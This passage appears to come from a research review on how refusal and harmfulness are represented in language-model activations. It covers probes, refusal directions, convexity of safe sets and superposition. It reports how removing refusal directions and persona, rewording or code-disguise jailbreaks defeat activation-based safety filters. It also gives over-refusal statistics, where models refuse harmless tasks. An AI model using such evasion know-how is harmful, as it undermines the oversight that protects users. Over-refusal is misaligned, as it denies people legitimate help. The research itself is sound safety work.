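The threshold was less stable than the direction. When *Refusal Localizes* reset the threshold for the damaged models using only harmless prompts, accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. A boundary fitted to one version of a model may therefore be in the wrong place for the next.

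In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim that their evidence supports better. They accept that steering along one direction can strongly affect refusal in a given model, but deny that this reveals a stable set of directions that encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting other abilities. Their weight experiments are good evidence against using the top alignment directions in this way, but provide little evidence about whether a probe can read safety from activations.

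### Privacy probes that work in one setting

Das and Fioretto provide more direct evidence for the shifting-boundary version. They studied assistants that hold personal records and talk to people who are allowed to see only some of them. For example, an insurance agent may need policy details but not information meant for a doctor. They follow the philosophical theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and which norms apply.

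They trained a general harmfulness probe on 2,000 attacks and 2,000 benign prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, then tested it on requests in the insurance scenario, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its accuracy never exceeded 65 percent at any layer and was close to chance at many later ones. Violations and permitted requests received almost the same scores, so a different threshold would not have helped much. Probes trained on the insurance scenario reached nearly 100 percent accuracy at all but the first few layers, in gpt-oss-20b and two larger models.

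That near-perfect accuracy probably overstates how well the probes handle new requests. The 16,000 examples came from only 80 prompts, each combined with 200 personal profiles. No prompt-and-profile pair appeared in both the training and test data, but the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles. The probes for whole conversations faced a harder test, on attacks from two automated methods absent from their training data. With the threshold at zero, they flagged every attack within five turns.

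Das and Fioretto also found that the probe directions for insurance and for a scheduling scenario were nearly perpendicular in Qwen 2.5 32B, with an average cosine of 0. They conclude that there is no universal concept of harmfulness, but this doesn't follow from perpendicular directions alone. If a violation in either scenario changes two separate coordinates, one probe might use the first and the other the second, and each would work in both scenarios. Testing each probe on the other scenario would show whether the boundary changes between them.

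The general probe's failure is stronger evidence, and *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) likewise found that broadly trained probes blocked most harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. But a probe trained only on jailbreaks was not trained to detect who may see an insurance record. To show that no single plane works in every setting, researchers would have to train one probe on many settings together and see it fail. In the test with split-up requests, one probe covered topics including hate speech, criminal advice and unqualified medical advice, and exceeded 90 percent accuracy. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also found that probes for 55 kinds of harm share a dominant direction that is useful for steering.

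Das and Fioretto's last privacy experiment suggests how a boundary could change with the setting while its components stay the same. They trained a separate probe to detect requests for each personal attribute, such as a diagnosis, then combined the probes for the attributes forbidden in the insurance scenario. The combined probes were more than 93.5 percent accurate at most later layers of Qwen 2.5 32B, and 98.18 percent accurate at the best one. For a doctor, a developer could leave out the diagnosis probe and keep the others.

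This requires the developer to know who is asking. A single plane would work for both recipients only if the model computed whether the recipient is allowed to have the information, much as it would have to compare requester and owner in the record example. Das and Fioretto fitted each privacy probe within one scenario, so their results do not show whether models store such a feature.

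## How many directions carry refusal and harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in each model they studied, but they did not rule out others. Researchers have since found many more. These directions could belong to separate boundaries or be different ways of pushing an activation across the same one.

### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization instead of averaging activations to search for directions that raise refusal when added and lower it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions controlled refusal about as well as difference-in-means directions, or better. Removing them also lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

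They then searched for whole sets of such directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, they define a refusal cone as

{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, and not all are zero},

where every direction in the set must control refusal. The definition excludes negative weights because moving backward along a refusal direction makes refusal less likely. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the cone's overall effect on refusal rose up to four dimensions and then leveled off.

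A refusal cone contains changes that one can make to an activation, whereas the cone-shaped classifiers of Uehara and colleagues enclose unsafe activations themselves. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y > 1. Every direction with non-negative coordinates raises x + y, so the upper-right quadrant is a refusal cone. Moving the activation (−3, −2) by 7 units along x takes it to (4, −2), where the model refuses, although (4, −2) is not in the quadrant. The cone is convex by definition, but this does not imply that the safe activations form a convex set.

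The boundary in this example is a single line, so a refusal cone is compatible with the single-plane view. If refusal depends only on w·h, adding any vector r with w·r > 0 makes refusal more likely. The squared cosines between w and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at least one of five such directions must have a cosine of 0.45 or less with w. The weakest direction in a cone should therefore become less effective as the dimension grows, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. This argument fits the results for adding directions better than those for removing them, because removing a unit direction r̂ lowers the score by (w·r̂)(r̂·h), which also depends on how far the activation extends along r̂.

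### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves an activation's projection on the other unchanged, but only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose a later layer adds max(0, y) to x, which turns the activation (1, 3) into (4, 3). If we remove the y component first, the later layer receives (1, 0) and doesn't change it, so the final x is 1 instead of 4.

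Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same effect in language models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered.

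Several directions still affected refusal much more than random directions did under this requirement, though each new one tended to have less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together reduced refusal further. Text optimized to suppress one of these directions could also do so, which means the direction responds to input and is not just a side effect of editing activations.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. But the directions could be separate inputs to one decision. If the model refuses when the sum of two inputs, a and b, exceeds a threshold, then removing a leaves b unchanged and removing both lowers the sum further, but the boundary is still a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimized all the directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

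### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-in-means directions for eleven kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones for each. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions computed from different prompts of the same kind usually had a cosine above 0.95, so the differences between kinds are not sampling noise.

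But a cosine of about 0.5 is not evidence of a shared refusal component, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is exactly 0.5.

Steering provides better evidence that the directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues steered three models along each direction and counted refusals of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the models refused half of each group without steering. The table shows some of the results for Gemma with strong steering. The last column gives the most common reason for refusing, from a separate test on 25 harmful prompts per direction.

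| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Help with crime | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 98% | 100% | Safety or ethics (60%) |

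Steering along the directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything and affected the reasons it gave. It did not help Gemma separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, since refusals of both rose together. The similar rates are partly a ceiling effect at this steering strength, but Joad and colleagues found much the same trade-off with weaker steering. The one clear exception was in Qwen 7B, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates near 50 percent, so it had almost no overall effect.

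Distinct directions can have the same effect if later layers respond to a component they share. If every pair of the eleven directions had a cosine of 0.5, each would have a cosine of 0.74 with their average, so a push along any one of them would move the activation 74 percent as far along the average as an equal push along the average itself. Stronger steering would make up the difference, and the rest of the push could affect the wording. Joad and colleagues' results with sparse autoencoders support this explanation. They found a small group of features that many kinds of refusal shared and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds.

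The directions were less interchangeable when the researchers removed them. In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven reversed at most 14 percent of refusals in a test set covering all the kinds, but removing a direction computed from all the kinds reversed 81 percent. This is consistent with a shared component that each single-kind direction only partly captures.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested how adding a direction changes the wording of refusals in the same Gemma model. They used questions about the model itself that it already declined, such as requests for its hidden instructions. When they added the direction for harmful requests, the model still declined more than 80 percent of the time, but its use of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was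 about 2 or lower. Adding the direction for questions about the model had a much smaller effect on how it refused harmful requests.

These results come from only 10 prompts per condition. Khindkar and Povarova compared the two kinds of refusal using classifiers that had only 10 examples of each class in 3,584 dimensions, so a perfect separating plane was practically guaranteed. They acknowledge this and base their causal claims on the steering results.

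### When one direction is not enough

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, safety refusals had a steering dimensionality of one, though several different directions worked about equally well.

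Wang and colleagues also studied refusals of harmless requests that came with an instruction to refuse everything. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's output incoherent. They conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. Another possible explanation is the difference in method, since they computed these directions from completed responses but computed the safety refusal directions from prompts. Directions that distinguish completed responses may not be the ones that cause the model to refuse.

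One direction may not always be enough for safety refusals either. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that removing a single direction had little effect in the larger Qwen 3 models, though adding the other directions did not reliably induce refusal.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

All these studies count directions that affect refusal, but refusing a request is different from recognizing that it is harmful. Adding either Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction or their refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. Their causal evidence that the directions differ is the test in which they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and it answered "Certainly" or "No."

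The result for the harmfulness direction in that test is more convincing than the result for the refusal direction. The model answered "Certainly" under the harmfulness direction, which is not how a model normally starts a refusal, so its judgment had probably changed. It answered "No" under the refusal direction, but Zhao and colleagues suggested in reply to a reader that this direction mainly elicits words that models use to refuse. "No" is one of those words, so the model might have said it whatever its judgment was.

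Other experiments also separate harmfulness from refusal. *HARC* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the cosine between its harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and drops in layers 20 to 28. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer of a multilingual model. In that model, the harm signal was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal grew toward the late layers. The two studies measured refusal differently, which may explain why only one found close alignment in the middle of the network. *HARC* derived both of its prompt directions by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts and changed only the token position between them, while the other study compared responses that refused with responses that complied.

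A model's recognition of harm normally contributes to refusal but does not guarantee it. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that when the parts of a model that carry out refusal were disabled, strengthening the harm signal did not restore refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what information refusal depends on by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. The experiment used 42 pairs of requests to OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Swapping more of the directions that represent moral content changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal stayed at the level produced by a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal also depended on broader moral content.

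Recognizing harm may require more directions than deciding to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' finding that the directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for other refusals. A polytope with a facet for each kind of harm could therefore describe harm recognition, even if a single plane describes the decision to refuse.

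### Over-refusal

Most refusal directions come from comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. These groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the comparison cannot separate the two. To keep harmfulness fixed, one can compare refused with answered requests among harmful prompts, and again among harmless ones. This requires examples of the model's mistakes, namely harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. If refusal added the same vector in both cases, the two comparisons would produce the same direction.

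In an appendix, Joad and colleagues report both comparisons for the same layer and token position. The cosine between the resulting directions averaged 0.28. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because repeating each comparison on different prompts gave cosines of 0.77 for harmless requests and 0.86 for harmful ones. The prompts may still differ in topic or wording, but the result is evidence against a single refusal vector for both harmful and harmless requests.

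*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied over-refusal in harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a sentence about making a dangerous chemical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for wrongly refused requests stayed close to those for answered requests of the same task, rather than to those for refused harmful requests. The over-refusal direction also varied between tasks. The table shows how much of each set of task-specific directions a single direction could capture.

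| Model | Harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Over-refusal needed more directions in all three models, but the difference was large only in Llama. The original Llama experiment had 48 wrongly refused requests, all from translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues later extended it to twelve tasks and 233 such requests, but 155 of these came from keyword identification. The evidence that over-refusal varies by task is therefore fairly good for Llama but weak for models in general.

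The difference mattered in practice for Llama. Removing the general refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55 to 25 percent, but also reduced correct refusals from 65 to 20 percent. Steering designed for each task gave a better trade-off. It eliminated over-refusal in the test and left correct refusals at 30 percent, though that is still less than half the original rate.

### What a single threshold would measure

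A threshold on the refusal direction may therefore track whether the model is about to refuse, not whether it recognizes harm. Such a filter tends to miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer and flag harmless ones that it is about to refuse. A filter based on harmfulness can avoid some of these errors because its output can differ from the model's decision. Zhao and colleagues built one and tested it on persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered. It classified 75 percent of them correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety filter.

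A harmfulness threshold can fail too. *HARC* examined three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active. Requests reworded by another model suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal, and Llama still complied. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. No threshold on either signal alone would have caught all three before the response began. Once Llama began writing harmful text, the harm signal was strong for the first two kinds and moderate for the third, so a filter that also monitors the response could still catch them.

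Training can also change how the two signals relate. The *HARC* method fine-tunes a model to activate both signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. This reduced average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But the method also trains the model directly to refuse harmful requests, so linking the two signals may account for only part of the improvement.

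## Whether points between safe activations are also safe

Anyone who models the safe set as a half-space or a polytope in activation space assumes that it is convex, so every activation on the segment between two safe ones must be safe too. To test this, we can take two safe activations h₀ and h₁ from the same layer and token position and compute

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

for several values of t between 0 and 1. We then put each h(t) into the model in place of the original activation, let the model write its response, and judge whether the response is harmful. A single harmful response would show that the safe set is not convex.

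We have to judge safety at h(t) from the model's response, because a linear probe that scores both ends of a segment as safe will also score every point between them as safe. The probe's score at h(t) is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends.

### Convexity of ordinary categories

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, roughly those for which many languages have a common word, form convex regions of the space in which people compare things. This would help people generalize, because someone who knows that two animals are birds could infer that an animal between them is also a bird. Convex regions also arise when people assign each object to the nearest prototype, because the points closer to one prototype than to another form a half-space.

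*On Convex Decision Regions in Deep Network Representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neural networks organize categories in this way. The study used a different network for each of five kinds of data: photographs (1,000 categories), wrist-motion recordings (4), spoken digits (10), newsgroup posts (20) and blood cell images (8). It computed two scores.

The Euclidean score is computed from pairs of inputs that the network assigned to the same category. Ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their activations are run through the remaining layers, and the score is the share of points that stay in the category. For the graph score, each activation is linked to its 10 nearest neighbors. The score is the share of points that belong to a category along the shortest path through these links between two of its members. The Euclidean score tests whether straight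 segments between members stay inside the category, as they must if it is a convex polytope. The graph score allows for curved shapes, since a path can follow the bend of a banana-shaped category while the straight segment between its tips leaves it.

Both scores were well above the level for random labels in all five domains, and fine-tuning the networks on the categories generally raised them. Categories that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be easier to recognize afterwards, but the correlations were only 0.24 for the Euclidean score and 0.22 for the graph score, so convexity accounted for about 5 or 6 percent of the variation.

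At the last layer, the activations that a network assigns to a given category always form a convex set in the Euclidean sense. The network chooses the category with the highest score, and each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. The activations for which one category scores higher than another therefore form a half-space, and the activations for which it scores higher than every other category form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. Similarly, the final normalized activations for which "Sorry" is a language model's most likely next token form a convex set. This does not extend to safe behavior, because a safe response can begin with many different tokens, and a union of convex sets need not be convex.

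Nobody appears to have published the same measurement with safety labels. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) applied the graph score to speech, and *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compared it with how well networks match people's odd-one-out choices.

It is also unclear whether such findings would support a convex safe set. If violence is a natural concept, Gärdenfors's proposal suggests that violent activations form a convex region. Two convex sets can divide a whole space only along a flat boundary, so the non-violent activations outside that region would also form a convex set only if its boundary were flat. Evidence that harms form compact, rounded regions would therefore count against a convex safe set.

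*From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that points between safe activations are also safe. It models the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B as many locally flat regions, several of which can together form a single curved, coherent structure. Safe behavior covers far more topics than any such structure, so it could easily be a union of regions with gaps between them.

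### Averages that match no text

The segment test is hard to interpret because no prompt produces most of the points between two activations. There are only countably many possible prompts, and so only countably many activations they can produce, but a segment contains uncountably many points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a related result for steering in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Under fairly general assumptions, adding a difference-in-means vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce.

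The proof does not account for computer rounding, and it does not rule out a prompt whose activations come very close to steered ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore also tested three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on unmodified activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

An experimenter can therefore learn how the model behaves at a typical midpoint only by setting an activation to that point. The result matters more for steering methods than for filters that only read activations. Steering can create an unsafe midpoint by moving an activation part of the way toward a safe average, while a filter never receives a midpoint that no text produces.

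Averaging also shortens activations. If two activations have equal length and are perpendicular, their midpoint is only 71 percent as long, so adding the same block output changes its direction more. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) avoids this possible artifact by rotating one activation toward the other while changing the length gradually. However, the resulting path is curved, and convexity is defined by straight segments.

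Whether an activation is safe also depends on the rest of the prompt. Suppose h₀ comes from a question about why the sky is blue and h₁ from a refused request for a poison. Putting h₀ into the second prompt might make the model explain how to poison someone, because the other token positions still contain the request. A fair test therefore needs both endpoints to be safe with the same surrounding text.

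### Plateaus and sudden jumps

Researchers have interpolated between activations mainly to learn how sensitive models are to small changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, described plateaus around real activations, where changing the activation has little effect on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, extended this work to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with points on the line segment between two activations and measured how far the model's final activation moved.

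Janiak and colleagues moved in a straight line between the activations for two prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For two prompts that differed only in whether a cloud was of "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They infer that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and similar prompts share one. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, though Gemma was an exception.

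This mildly supports convexity. If a segment between two safe activations crosses only the stable regions at its ends, nearly every point on it behaves like one of the safe endpoints. But a third region could lie between those two, and median curves over many pairs might not show it. The experiments also measured the immediate output rather than whole responses, and they used prompts unrelated to safety.

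A boundary can be flat even if the output changes abruptly when activations cross it. The jump seems to build up over many layers. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and narrowed the jump between them. The plateaus disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

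Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for Feature-Specific Error Correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of these plateaus. They rotated activations toward mixtures of two directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, and recorded how far they could go before the output changed by a set amount. In rescaled coordinates, the edge of the plateau closely followed the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1,

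with p around 2.3 across six models. This curve runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and passes through about (0.74, 0.74), while the straight line between the same ends passes through (0.5, 0.5). The edge therefore bulges outward, as it does for any p above 1, and the plateau is convex in the slices they measured. Their figures are medians over 30 activations, which could smooth out irregular shapes. And even if every plateau is convex, a safe set that consists of many plateaus may not be.

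### The refusal and compliance basins

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to safety. The researchers moved along circles through real activations and measured where later layers draw neighboring points together and where they spread them apart. Real activations lay in separate basins, where neighboring points stay close together, divided by barriers where they spread strongly apart. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.938 in every model tested. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, likewise found no plateaus around activations built from sparse-autoencoder features. An averaged activation may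 therefore behave unlike a real one even if it looks statistically normal.

Finlayson and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations along the refusal direction in its responses to "Why is the sky blue?" and "How do I poison someone?" Many response tokens had two basins, one containing activations from the answer and the other containing those from the refusal. Moving only the activation of the sky answer's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse.

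A needless refusal does no harm, so both basins are safe for the question about the sky, and the segment between them would probably pass the test. Only the refusal basin is safe for the poison request. An experiment would have to find an unsafe basin between two safe ones to contradict convexity, and Finlayson and colleagues did not look for one.

### What steering along a line can reveal

A straight line meets a convex set in one unbroken stretch. So if the safe set is convex, increasing the steering strength can make an unsafe model safe and later unsafe, but once a safe model becomes unsafe, increasing the strength further cannot make it safe again.

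*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that as steering toward refusal grew stronger, the refusal rate for unsafe requests rose to a peak of 90 to 95 percent in Qwen3 4B and 40 to 77 percent in Qwen3 1.7B, then collapsed to nearly zero. This is evidence that the activations that lead to refusal do not form a half-space, because a straight line that enters a half-space never leaves it. The result is compatible with a bounded convex set. The paper attributes the collapse to disrupted reasoning, so the models did not necessarily become harmful again.

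If "safe" means only that the output does no harm, a straight line through activation space can easily go from safe to unsafe and back to safe, which convexity rules out. For example, when a model that refuses a harmful request is steered away from refusal, moderate steering produces a harmful answer, but extreme steering produces harmless gibberish. The harmful state then lies between two harmless ones. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports signs of this. Attack success did not rise or fall steadily with steering strength, and steered models were often close to giving no real response, which never happened without steering. The paper suggests that steering in a straight line may move the model into and out of a region with a nonlinear shape.

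The set of all activations that lead to no harm is therefore almost certainly not convex. The set of activations that lead to safe and coherent responses is more useful in practice, and the gibberish counterexample does not apply to it.

Steering vectors also work unevenly. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that effects vary across examples, some behaviors resist steering, and some vectors produce the opposite of the intended behavior. They trace much of this to biases involving answer tokens and positions. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed the same way and when the two classes were well separated along the steering direction.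 Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction approximates the behavior poorly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis about separation.

Such unevenness is better evidence against a half-space than against convexity. Suppose a behavior occurs in the convex set 1 ≤ x ≤ 3. Adding 2 to x moves an activation at 0 into the set and one at 2 out of it, so the same vector has opposite effects. Finlayson and colleagues found that overshooting or undershooting mattered when they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. On text from a new source, the best fixed strength left 8.2 percent of next tokens non-Chinese. Choosing the strength for each activation so that the activation landed in a basin reduced this to 6.6 percent.

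### One polytope, two pieces

A one-dimensional example shows how a polytope in the feature space of SaP's encoder can be non-convex in activation space. Suppose an activation is a single number h, and the encoder computes

z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h).

If one facet has a weight of −1 on both features and a limit of −1, its constraint is −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −1. Since z₁ + z₂ = |h|, this means |h| ≥ 1. The constraint is a half-space in the features, but the safe activations form two separate pieces, h ≤ −1 and h ≥ 1. The points −1 and 1 are safe, but their midpoint, 0, is not. Moving activations to the nearest safe point would also push nearly identical activations far apart, sending 0.1 to 1 and −0.1 to −1.

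If all the facet weights are non-negative, the safe set is convex in activation space. Each feature ReLU(w·h + b) is a convex function of h, so its value midway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and the points where a convex function is at or below a limit form a convex set. The safe set is the intersection of these sets over all the facets, so it is convex too. The safe set can also be convex when some weights are negative. For example, −ReLU(h) ≤ −1 holds exactly when h ≥ 1.

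Chen and colleagues' training loss penalizes large facet weights but does not require them to be non-negative, so SaP's safe set might not be convex in activation space. Non-convexity is one possible reason SaP protected Ministral only with the encoder. Uehara and colleagues' cones generally leave a safe set that is non-convex even in feature space.

A developer could require non-negative weights, but the resulting safe set would fit badly if the activations that actually lead to safe behavior do not form a convex set. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves a similar limit for units built from ReLU neurons in sparse autoencoders. These units can approximate a region as closely as desired only if the region is convex, apart from differences with zero probability. Even for a smooth convex region, the paper's bound on the error shrinks more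 slowly in higher dimensions, in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)) for m neurons in r dimensions. Doubling the neurons halves this bound in 3 dimensions, but halving it in 21 dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many neurons.

### Convexity is still an assumption

Existing experiments neither establish nor contradict convexity for safe and coherent behavior, so methods that rely on it are assuming it. A direct test could interpolate between the activations at the first token of two different safe responses to the same harmful request, such as a refusal and an offer of general safety advice. The surrounding text would be identical, and the two endpoints would be safe in different ways. Using two similar refusals would make the test much easier to pass.

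Random sampling could show that harmful points between safe activations are rare, but not that there are none. If researchers tested one random point on each of 1,000 random segments and found no harmful responses, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such points are harmful. That might be good enough for steering ordinary conversations.

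## What superposition does to a flat boundary

Superposition stores features along overlapping directions, so a filter that measures one feature also picks up a little of the others. Whether this spoils a flat boundary depends on how many features are active at once and how the model has arranged them.

### Why networks share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

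*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example of why sharing dimensions is useful. Two features share one dimension with opposite signs, so h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If we read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, we make a mistake only when both are active. With p = 0.01, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A linear formula that estimates f₁ from h can explain only half of the variance in f₁, however rare the features are. But a safety filter only needs to detect whether f₁ is active, and a threshold at h = ½ does that with one error in 10,000 inputs.

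Later work has revised parts of this picture. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts originally motivated the idea of superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features also produce such neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that the width a toy network needs to represent all its features grows with the average number active at once. The most important revision for flat boundaries is in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which shows that a network can store features as directions that a linear readout can't recover accurately.

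### How much noise other features add

Let a₀ be the unit direction for a harm feature, and let x be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. If k other features are active at strength 1 along unit directions a₁, …, aₖ, the activation is

h = x a₀ + a₁ + … + aₖ,

and its projection on the harm direction is

a₀·h = x + a₀·a₁ + … + a₀·aₖ.

Everything after x is interference. Suppose the directions are random and independent. Each overlap a₀·aⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero. The overlap is the coordinate of aⱼ along a₀, and the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Because the overlap averages zero, 1/d is also its variance. The variances of k independent overlaps add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

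With d = 4,096 and a threshold at 0.5, the normal approximation gives these error rates:

| Other active features | Standard deviation of the interference | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

When the harm feature is present, the chance of missing it is the same, because interference below −0.5 pulls the score under the threshold. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives the same variance and finds in simulations that the normal approximation is accurate when errors are rare. Vompa also bounds the chance of an error in at least one feature. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, at most 26 of them active, and no other noise, the bound guarantees with 99 percent probability that every readout is within 0.5 of its true value.

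Training fixes the directions that this calculation treats as random, so a given set of active features always produces the same interference. A false alarm rate of 0.07 percent therefore means that about 7 in 10,000 random combinations of features trigger the filter every time they occur.

Steering causes interference too. Adding 10a₀ to an activation changes the readout of a typical unrelated feature by 10/64, or about 0.16. Among a million features with random directions, about 700 would have their readouts rise by more than 0.5.

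### Typical and worst-case combinations

A typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64. When the signs are mixed, 100 such overlaps mostly cancel and leave about 10/64. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 100/64, or about 1.6, and 32 of them would be enough to reach the threshold. To keep interference small, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to k in the typical case and k² in the worst case.

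Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k², while a nonlinear method that solves for the active features needs only about k times a logarithm. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the example of a million concepts with 100 active. Linear recovery would then need about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear recovery about 920, and a typical model has 4,096. Both estimates are rough because the calculation sets the unknown constants in the formulas to 1.

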